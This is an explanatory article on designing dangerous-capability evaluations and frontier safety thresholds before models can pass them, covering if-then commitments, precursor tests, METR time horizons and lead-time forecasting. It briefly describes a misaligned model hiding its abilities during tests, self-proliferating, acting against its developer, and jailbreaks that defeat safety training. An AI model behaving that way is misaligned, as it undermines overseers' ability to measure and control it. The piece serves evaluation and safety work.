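# Building dangerous-capability evaluations before models can pass them

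## Why the test has to exist before the capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do government institutes and a few independent groups. The results matter because several of those companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop work, once a model reaches a stated level of ability. A company can keep that promise only if someone has already built a test for that level. Building one can take months, and models keep improving in the meantime.

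Much of the early vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). The paper separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it is inclined to do. It considers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its own environment, earn money and run other AI systems). It advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it uses them to cause harm unprompted.

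A model's score on a dangerous-capability test depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that testers use to draw out the most the model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

### From threshold to test to safeguard

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place, or to stop work, if a model shows a specified capability. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. Holden Karnofsky worked through one example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

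His threshold is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are all anyone needs to run the model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Secure storage is necessary because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model.

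Designing the test is the hard part. Ideally, researchers would recruit people without expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, tell everyone to make the weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky listed substitutes. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. A human expert could play the part of a future model, advising novices over a chat service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated questions. This option is especially useful for building tests ahead of time because it doesn't need a capable model. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions about chemistry and biology, and most evaluations in 2024 were roughly this simple.

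Answering such questions is much easier than advising a weapon-maker. A model that fails them probably cannot give that advice, but passing does not show that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, in which the developer acts when results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

### Where the commitments came from

Shevlane and colleagues had already proposed that developers study weaker models before a large training run, test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were worrying enough. METR, a nonprofit that develops dangerous-capability evaluations, put this in the form of a company policy. Painter, METR's policy director, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR formulated the idea in early 2023 with Paul Christiano and other advisers.

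METR, then called ARC Evals, published the public version, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in 2023. It asked developers to state which observations would mean further scaling was unsafe, which protections they needed, how they would catch early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check on them. METR expected the proposal to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger, because those who thought catastrophe was near would get a pause when the evidence called for one, while those who thought it remote would lose little beyond the effort of testing. METR acknowledged that the proposal depends on accurate tests, and warned that researchers might never manage to build tests that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

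Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with substantial advice. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework by the time of Karnofsky's paper. These documents, generally called frontier safety policies, differed in how firmly they committed the company to a specific response if a model met a given condition. OpenAI barred the release of any model whose risk score stayed above "medium" after safeguards, while Google DeepMind still chose its safeguards case by case.

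Sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Regulators have also taken up the idea. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The companies keep revising their policies. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its own in February 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was doing the same.

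Governments have also set up testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates models for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, builds and runs tests and works with developers and government institutes.

### What goes wrong without lead time

Lead time is the time between having a working test and the arrival of a model that can pass it. When a developer promises to add safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability, but no test for that capability exists, nobody finds that the condition has been met. The safeguards therefore never become due, and the developer can honestly say that it has broken no promise.

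Anthropic recognized this difficulty in 2023. It had modelled its AI safety levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, while the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody has built. So it defined only ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level up. It promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and so on for each later level.

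A test that comes late may find the capability only after people are using the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, even after release. In an earlier, harmless case, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, could significantly improve its performance.

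The consequences of discovering a dangerous capability late depend on who holds the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen. Anthropic's 2023 plan for such a discovery in a model it had deployed was to halt deployment to new customers and review existing uses for serious risks.

Models can also cross a danger threshold between two tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and to set its tests to trigger a factor of six below the level that worried it. A model that fell just short of the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This margin depends on the tests locating the danger level precisely. In October 2024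 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

Safeguards also take time to build, so a test needs to be ready early enough to leave time for them. Painter recalled someone at a small company saying that strong information security might mean taking its entire team of thirty off research. A test that is ready a week before the model protects people only if the developer is willing to leave the model unused while it builds the safeguards.

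A test is also less credible if its designers have already seen what the model can do and have a product waiting, because they know which result would allow its release. They can set the passing score just above the model's score without consciously meaning to cheat. Anthropic's first policy shows how hard it is to distinguish this from a legitimate correction. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training and analyse the risk. If it then judged the test too conservative, it could write new evaluations, update the public policy and resume training. The provision is reasonable, because tests can be too easy. But an outsider can judge the correction only if the original test and its passing score were on record beforehand.

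In a small case from 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks listed in its policy without amending the policy. The text was ambiguous, but it arguably required an amendment. Anthropic considered the new tasks a stronger assessment, and they may well have been. Readers could notice the change because the old tasks were in a public document.

Developers can also fit the model to the test. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and recommended that testers keep some evaluations private. Privacy also matters because someone else could train a model on a published set of dangerous questions.

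Designers of early tests have to guess which capability will matter most and how a model will acquire it. Karnofsky conceded in his Carnegie Endowment paper that many of the evaluations of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two. He thought the work worthwhile anyway, partly because many different threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong protection of the weights, so preparation can still be useful if the guess about the threat is wrong. Developers also guess when they watch for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one, because the abilities may not appear in that order.

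Even a good early test eventually saturates, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted evaluations to span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could watch scores climb towards a threshold. Painter reported that METR had spent months designing AI research tasks to fill an eight-hour day for researchers from top laboratories, and that by early 2025 models performed about as well on them as the humans did in their first two hours. He expected even tasks of that difficulty to saturate soon, after which developers could no longer rely on the "inability argument", the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

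METR tracks this kind of progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is how long a skilled person takes to do the work, so a model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

### The evals gap

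In November 2024, a year after the first policies appeared, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* argued that tests were not being developed fast enough for the decisions that depended on them. Apollo Research thought that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good evaluations existed and underestimated how long it took to make more.

Some tests did not yet exist. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", but nobody had specified what those were, so evaluators had to guess what to test for. Anthropic was still preparing the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, according to its October 2024 policy. Apollo Research inferred that no full set of ASL-4 evaluations existed, though it knew of individual tests that would belong in one.

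People at AI companies, government institutes and universities told Apollo Research that the evaluations that did exist were spot checks, each covering a few of the ways a given harm could occur. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because Apollo Research was giving its own impression of conversations and had conducted no structured interviews. It also builds evaluations for a living and was asking funders to pay for more of them. Its account of the labour involved is easier to check.

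By one estimate, building a single good suite can occupy a small research team full-time for several months, and running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort. SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, shows where the time goes. Evaluators often used it as a stand-in for a model's ability to work autonomously or speed up AI research, but a significant number of the problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve, which made the reported scores misleading. Repairing it meant hiring skilled software engineers to check problems by hand. These were ordinary coding tasks with public answers, and a test of weapons expertise is presumably no easier to get right.

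Apollo Research regarded elicitation as an unsolved research question. Evaluators had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried or to put an upper limit on what a model could do. Apollo pointed to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers search for them before release, yet users had found new ones within hours or days of almost every recent launch. Evaluators can likewise miss dangerous capabilities that users later find, because they have few people and little time compared with everyone who will use the model. Anthropic had admitted the month before that some of its evaluations lacked even simple techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

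Apollo Research expected the gap to widen. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and testing an agent that carries out long tasks takes far more work than marking answers to questions. Apollo Research also predicted that companies might attack a test, or even go to court over it, once a result could delay a product worth billions. In 2024 few people had reason to contest a result, because most models stayed below the thresholds with expensive consequences. Apollo Research believed that money, people and time could close the gap, but it did not expect decisions to wait for better tests.

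This was the state of the field in 2024. Since then, models have begun to approach or reach the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyber attack, the first OpenAI model to do so.

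## Setting a threshold for a capability no model has yet

A company can announce that a model has met a threshold only if it wrote the threshold down beforehand, usually when no model was close to meeting it. The people who write it therefore have to predict a harm that has not happened, decide which ability would make it possible, and find a way to tell when models are approaching that ability.

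### From a feared harm to a trigger score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the usual procedure from the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer works out how future models could cause harm and picks precursor capabilities to watch for. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for an ability, and tries to get each new model to do them. If a model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions. For this to work, the developer must also specify exactly which ability it fears and what score counts as success.

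A harmless example shows how the steps connect. Suppose the organisers of an amateur bread competition worry that AI models will ruin it. They begin by describing how that would happen. Someone who has never baked follows a model's advice for a few weekends, enters, and beats people who have practised for years, until the practised bakers stop coming. This description already narrows the search for a capability to test. Producing good recipes isn't enough to threaten the competition, because beginners can already find good recipes and still fail with them.

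Next they name the ability the story depends on, which here is guiding a beginner through baking a whole loaf, by text and photographs, well enough to give them a good chance of a prize. "Good at baking" would be too loose, since a model could know a lot about bread and still be a useless coach.

The organisers then look for a precursor. Beginners mostly fail because they can't tell what has gone wrong with their dough, so a coach must recognise a fault and suggest a remedy. The organisers expect models to do this for single faults before they can guide someone through the whole process.

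For the proxy task, the organisers collect 200 photographs of failed loaves and ask a panel of bakers to agree on what went wrong in each. The model has to name the cause and the fix. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on such a test is reassuring only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. Otherwise, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. For example, a model that cannot diagnose any of the loaves might still help the beginner by recommending a bread machine and a recipe that almost never fails.

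The last step is to set the threshold score. No model can coach yet, so nobody has seen a dangerous score, but the organisers can use people instead. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) notes that human experts who stand in for a future model also provide a benchmark for later models. Twenty bakers of varying skill could each coach some beginners over a chat service and then take the photograph test themselves. If the coaches who score below 70 percent almost never produce a prize-winner, then 70 percent is a fair estimate of the danger level. The organisers might act at 50 percent to leave a safety buffer.

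Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical threshold for a model's ability to act autonomously. A model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50 percent, in aggregate, of a published list of tasks, or if it could reach that score with extra training and tools costing less than 1 percent as much as its original training. The policy set no such number for biological weapons, for which Anthropic still had to work out the threat models with outside experts.

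### What has to be true for a precursor to give warning

Testing for a precursor is useful only if the precursor appears before the dangerous capability and testers notice it early enough to act. Barnett and Thiergart divide this into separate assumptions, and they think developers cannot currently justify most of them.

One assumption behind using a precursor as the threshold is that a model needs it to develop the dangerous ability. If a model can develop the ability without the precursor, testers could get no warning. Some orderings seem safe to assume. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers understand little about how capabilities arise in training, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no good method for showing that one ability must come before another.

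Testers must also be able to measure the precursor. Performance on the proxy task has to track it, and testers have to get the model to perform as well as it can.

The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability has to be wide enough. Developers often measure this gap in training compute, but nobody can predict its size or be sure that it exists. Both abilities might depend on a third factor and arrive together. In the bread competition, a model that learns to follow live video might become able to diagnose faults and coach beginners in the same month. A model could also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

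The less often a developer tests, the wider the gap needs to be. If a model crosses the gap in three months, weekly tests give ample warning, but twice-yearly tests may give none. This is why Anthropic's 2023 policy paired its buffer with a limit on how much a model could grow between tests.

Developers must track everything that makes models more capable, because a rule based only on compute will miss other sources of improvement. Better data, a new architecture or a better training method can each produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tracking these inputs than they are elsewhere, because developers know what they have changed and evaluators could follow the changes if the law required honest reports.

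Finally, someone has to use those inputs to forecast accurately what the next model will be able to do. Forecasters normally earn trust through a record of correct predictions, but in 2024 no such record existed. If dangerous models are only a few generations away, there may not be time to build one.

All of this assumes that the developer has thought of the right harms. Barnett and Thiergart believe that this assumption might one day be justifiable for deliberate misuse, where evaluators need to find only what malicious people could find. They consider it infeasible to justify for AI systems acting on their own, which may find ways of causing harm that no human has considered.

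The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system would stop unless the experts judged that the assumptions held with very high probability. The paper also argues that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably have to halt such work immediately. Readers who think this goes too far can still use the list of assumptions to check a developer's reasoning.

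A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes three possible outcomes of testing for a precursor. The bread competition can illustrate each one, with a photograph test every six months and a trigger at 50 percent.

- **Warning in time.** A model scores 30 percent in January and 55 percent in July. The organisers change their rules, and a model that can coach a prize-winner appears the following spring.
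- **Tests too infrequent.** A model scores 30 percent in January. By April its successor can coach a prize-winner, and the organisers find out in July.
- **No warning.** A model becomes able to coach a prize-winner without ever having shown the precursor on its own. It may still score 30 percent on the photographs, or it may gain both abilities at once.

Testing more often helps when the gap is narrow, but not if the precursor never appears by itself. Neither paper gives an example of a dangerous ability that arrived this way. The argument is that nobody can rule it out. That is a good reason not to rely on precursors alone, but it is little evidence of how often they will fail.

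The harm from a missed warning also depends on the threat. If people might misuse a model, a developer that misses the precursor can still find the dangerous ability by testing the finished model before release, provided that nobody has stolen the weights. But when the threat is the model itself acting against its developer, the danger may begin during training or internal use, and a test of the finished model may come too late. Developers therefore most need precursors to work for this second threat, where Barnett and Thiergart find the assumptions hardest to defend.

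They conclude that developers should set their limits much lower than they would if tests were reliable. Once a limit triggers, the developer should stop until it has a principled argument for safety. They expect developers to face strong pressure to settle for a quick, incomplete fix instead, or to argue that the science is too young for one result to justify a halt.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

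Building tests for a capability takes months, so a developer can build them for only a few capabilities. Karnofsky complained that the thresholds in circulation in 2024 came mostly from company policies, with little explanation of how they were chosen. His paper calls a threshold capability a "tripwire" and gives five requirements for a good one.

A tripwire needs a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, and the harm has to be difficult to prevent. If a quick, cheap measure would prevent it, the developer should take that measure now and doesn't need an if-then commitment.

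The potential damage has to be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. The estimate has to account for how people would respond. A model that is excellent at fraud might not meet the threshold, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents and limit the total loss.

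The description of the capability should be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", Karnofsky's term for the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, that might mean testing whether a model can guide an amateur through a whole safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer would have no practical way to show this, so it should act as if the model has the capability. Designers of cheaper tests can use any task that a model would have to manage to pass the limit eval, the same logic that Barnett and Thiergart apply to proxy tasks.

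The final requirement is that the capability might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky therefore mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have, and imagined a model working through a computer, as a remote employee would.

Of his six candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber attack, one is cheap mass persuasion and one is the automation of AI research. The differences are clear in two of them: advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon, and dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities.

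A model reaches the weapons tripwire when it can advise as well as a human expert would. Karnofsky thought damage in the trillions of dollars was plausible, based on COVID-19. The same capability also seems unlikely to help defenders enough to cancel the risk, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives as a reason for requiring stronger safeguards at its equivalent threshold. The limit eval would be a laboratory trial with a harmless organism.

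The vulnerability tripwire concerns a model that far exceeds human performance in a narrow field, so no expert can serve as a benchmark. Karnofsky suggested giving the model to vulnerability researchers and checking whether they found vulnerabilities significantly faster. That would be easier to run than a laboratory trial, although someone would still have to judge how valuable each discovery was. The case for serious harm is weaker, because software companies could use the same model to find and repair their own flaws. The danger comes mainly if flaws are discovered faster than they are repaired. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and Karnofsky thought that many comparable exploits could plausibly push losses into the tens of billions a year. He conceded that further analysis might show this tripwire to be unjustified.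 OpenAI nevertheless declared in September 2026 that its Critical threshold for cyber attack had been met.

Karnofsky intended his list to start a discussion. He based it on rough estimates and on conversations with staff at companies and government institutes. No one had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

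### Precise thresholds and vague ones

Karnofsky introduced his requirement about limit evals because the companies had worded their thresholds in ways that left a lot of room for interpretation. This mattered little while models failed even easy tests, but once models pass them, someone has to decide what "significantly" means.

The thresholds for helping non-experts with weapons are similar enough to compare. The Anthropic wording below comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The other two are early wordings that Karnofsky quoted in 2024, and should not be taken as either company's current text.

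| Company and date | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | It can "significantly help" |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course | Create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | "Meaningfully improved assistance" |
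| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A non-expert | Develop known biological threats | "Significantly enabling", compared with other means |

The three companies describe roughly the same person, and all three use an adverb to specify how much the model must help. Suppose a trial finds that 15 percent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the model and 10 percent without it. One reader could call that a significant improvement because the success rate rose by half. Another could disagree because the great majority failed either way. Both readings fit the wording, and the developer decides which to use.

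Anthropic narrowed the question somewhat in its 2025 policy. It would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise. It said in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a confidential list of particular weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Keeping the list secret is sensible because publishing it could help an attacker, but it means that the public cannot check whether a model has done something on the list.

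By July 2026 Anthropic had defined the people and the harm in its thresholds more exactly. Its threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, using the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Its threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. But Anthropic also said it could not yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold.

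A precise threshold can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic had set its threshold for autonomy at a score of 50 percent on a set of tasks. In October 2024, it concluded that the abilities it had chosen, at that level, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to further testing, and explained that it had wanted to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In the same revision, it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

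If Anthropic's later judgement is right, the original trigger could have paused training for no good reason. The specific number still had an advantage, because outsiders could see Anthropic abandon it and ask why. A company that has promised to act when a model can "significantly help" someone can reinterpret that phrase without changing the wording.

A developer can describe the danger in general terms and attach a dated test and score, which gives some of the benefits of each approach. It can still replace the test if it publishes the old version beside the new one and explains the difference. The general description still applies if the test turns out to be badly chosen, and the score makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

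### The thresholds that Anthropic left for later

A developer can also postpone the choice. Anthropic did this in 2023 for every level above ASL-3, saying it was too early to define them with any confidence. It guessed that ASL-4 might apply once AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, or once a model could copy itself and survive in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic warned that these guesses would probably be very different from the final version.

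Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, in time but set no date. Once a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, the company could not train it further until the ASL-4 tests existed. This let Anthropic learn from weaker models first, but the deadline could come with little notice in the middle of a training run, when stopping would be expensive. Anthropic also expected the work to be difficult. A misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to hide its abilities during a test, and it might be hard to predict what a large group of models could do together.

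On 31 March 2025, eighteen months after making the promise, Anthropic named two thresholds that it expected to require more than ASL-3 safeguards. One concerned automated AI research. The other, which was not in the October 2024 policy, was the ability to substantially improve a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic defined this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. It expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but left describing them to a future update. Six weeks later, the May edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did not change the entry.

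In the March revision Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define each level's tests one level ahead. It argued that models do not gain dangerous capabilities in neat groups, so waiting for a whole level and then defining the next one added needless complexity. This is a fair point, as a model might become expert in biology long before it can automate research. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, the deadline had not yet arrived, because by its own account all its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards.

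The replacement gives less lead time. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would reconsider its list of thresholds while upgrading a model's safeguards, and check then that the model was well short of any higher threshold. By that point the model already exists, and the company has a reason to want it released. Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

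Anthropic no longer builds its recommendations around AI safety levels. In its July 2026 policy, it commits to protections against novel chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, strong enough to withstand well-funded and well-staffed attackers, but does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

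None of these versions of the policy has a threshold specifically for cyber attack. In 2025 Anthropic listed it as a capability to investigate, because the right threshold was unclear and defenders might benefit from the same abilities. The four thresholds in the 2026 policy cover non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

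## Estimating how much time is left

Once a developer has written down a threshold, it needs to know whether it can get ready before a model reaches it. It has to build the test and check that it works, run it on a new model and decide what the result means, and put the safeguards in place. Together these jobs must take no longer than the capability takes to arrive:

> time to build and validate the test + time to run it and decide + time to put safeguards in place ≤ time until the capability arrives

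The left side is a matter of project planning. Apollo Research estimated that building one good suite would take a small team several months. Running a test is quicker. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Anthropic's 2025 policy allows about a month for testing and the decision that follows.

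A company can shorten the total time by tightening its security while its researchers build the test. But it then pays for safeguards before it has any evidence that it needs them.

The right side needs a forecast. The simplest one assumes that ability grows exponentially and doubles every *d* months. The time until the capability arrives is then:

> *d* × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of one hour and the threshold is eight hours. The time horizon has to double three times, to two hours, then four, then eight. Suppose also that preparation takes 12 months: six to build the test, one to run it and decide, and five for the safeguards.

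| Doubling time | Time until eight hours | Time left after 12 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | None |
| 89 days | Just under 9 months | About 3 months late |

All three rates are realistic. METR has published estimates of seven months and 89 days for different periods, and its estimate for models since 2023 is a little over four months.

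The doubling time matters more than the exact threshold. If the danger begins at 16 hours instead of eight, the developer has four more months, which is one doubling at the middle rate. If ability doubles every 89 days instead of every seven months, the developer has a year less.

### What happened to the seven-month trend

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. The leading model at the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. METR later put its time horizon at 60 minutes.

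Someone planning from those numbers would have expected an eight-hour model around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes late that year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Growing from one hour to 12 in a year means doubling every three and a third months. A team that began 12 months of preparation in February 2025, expecting to finish nine months early, would have finished with a model already past the eight-hour threshold.

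In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On the older, smaller set, it had been 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. METR believed that the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Two versions of GPT-4 scored much lower on the new set and GPT-5 scored much higher, which made the trend between them steeper.

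A planner has to choose one of these rates. The shorter periods reflect current training methods better, but they contain fewer models, so a single unusual release can move the estimate. Overestimating the rate is less harmful than underestimating it, because a developer that assumes 89 days when the true figure is seven months finishes its test early, while the opposite mistake means finishing it after the model arrives.

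METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker performance on work that requires judgement.

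### How large the errors can be

METR does not observe a time horizon directly. It gives a model about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

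In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in this procedure. The software had been penalising large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Fixing this lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but METR's January figures do not. An error of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling, so at a four-month doubling time it moves the arrival date by five or six weeks.

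Other uncertainties are larger. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The estimate can also depend heavily on a few tasks. It fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, and almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR's analyst thought the scores were probably genuine.

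On the lower figure, Opus 4.6 had not quite reached eight hours. The seven-month trend was still too low, since it gave about 3.3 hours for February 2026, which is below even the bottom of METR's interval.

Separating errors in the growth rate of time horizons from errors in their level helps with planning. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons were less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between individuals, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given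 the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a similar doubling time, 4.8 months. But it puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Because "eight hours" may mean different abilities on different sets of tasks, a developer has to express its threshold and its model's present level on the same set.

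The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails over part of the range. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for models, so increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so a doubling time that covers those years may overstate future growth on longer tasks. However, time horizons grew at least as fast from 1 hour to 12, which is above that range.

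Growth can also speed up while the developer is preparing. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI models were helping Anthropic to build better ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a general index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The developer that expects three doublings of four months each is planning for 12 months. If growth becomes 1.9 times faster after the first doubling, the other two take a little over four months in total, and the capability arrives after about eight months.

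Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overstate what models can do in real work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of research task that its models complete at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, while real research is messier.

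How much this matters depends on the threshold. Naam's evidence is closer to what developers fear from automated research, but tasks like METR's may be a better guide to finding software flaws, where an attacker can see immediately whether an exploit works. In either case, a slower trend in real work is a reason to measure real work, and a developer that assumes the slower rate without measuring it risks building its evaluations too late.

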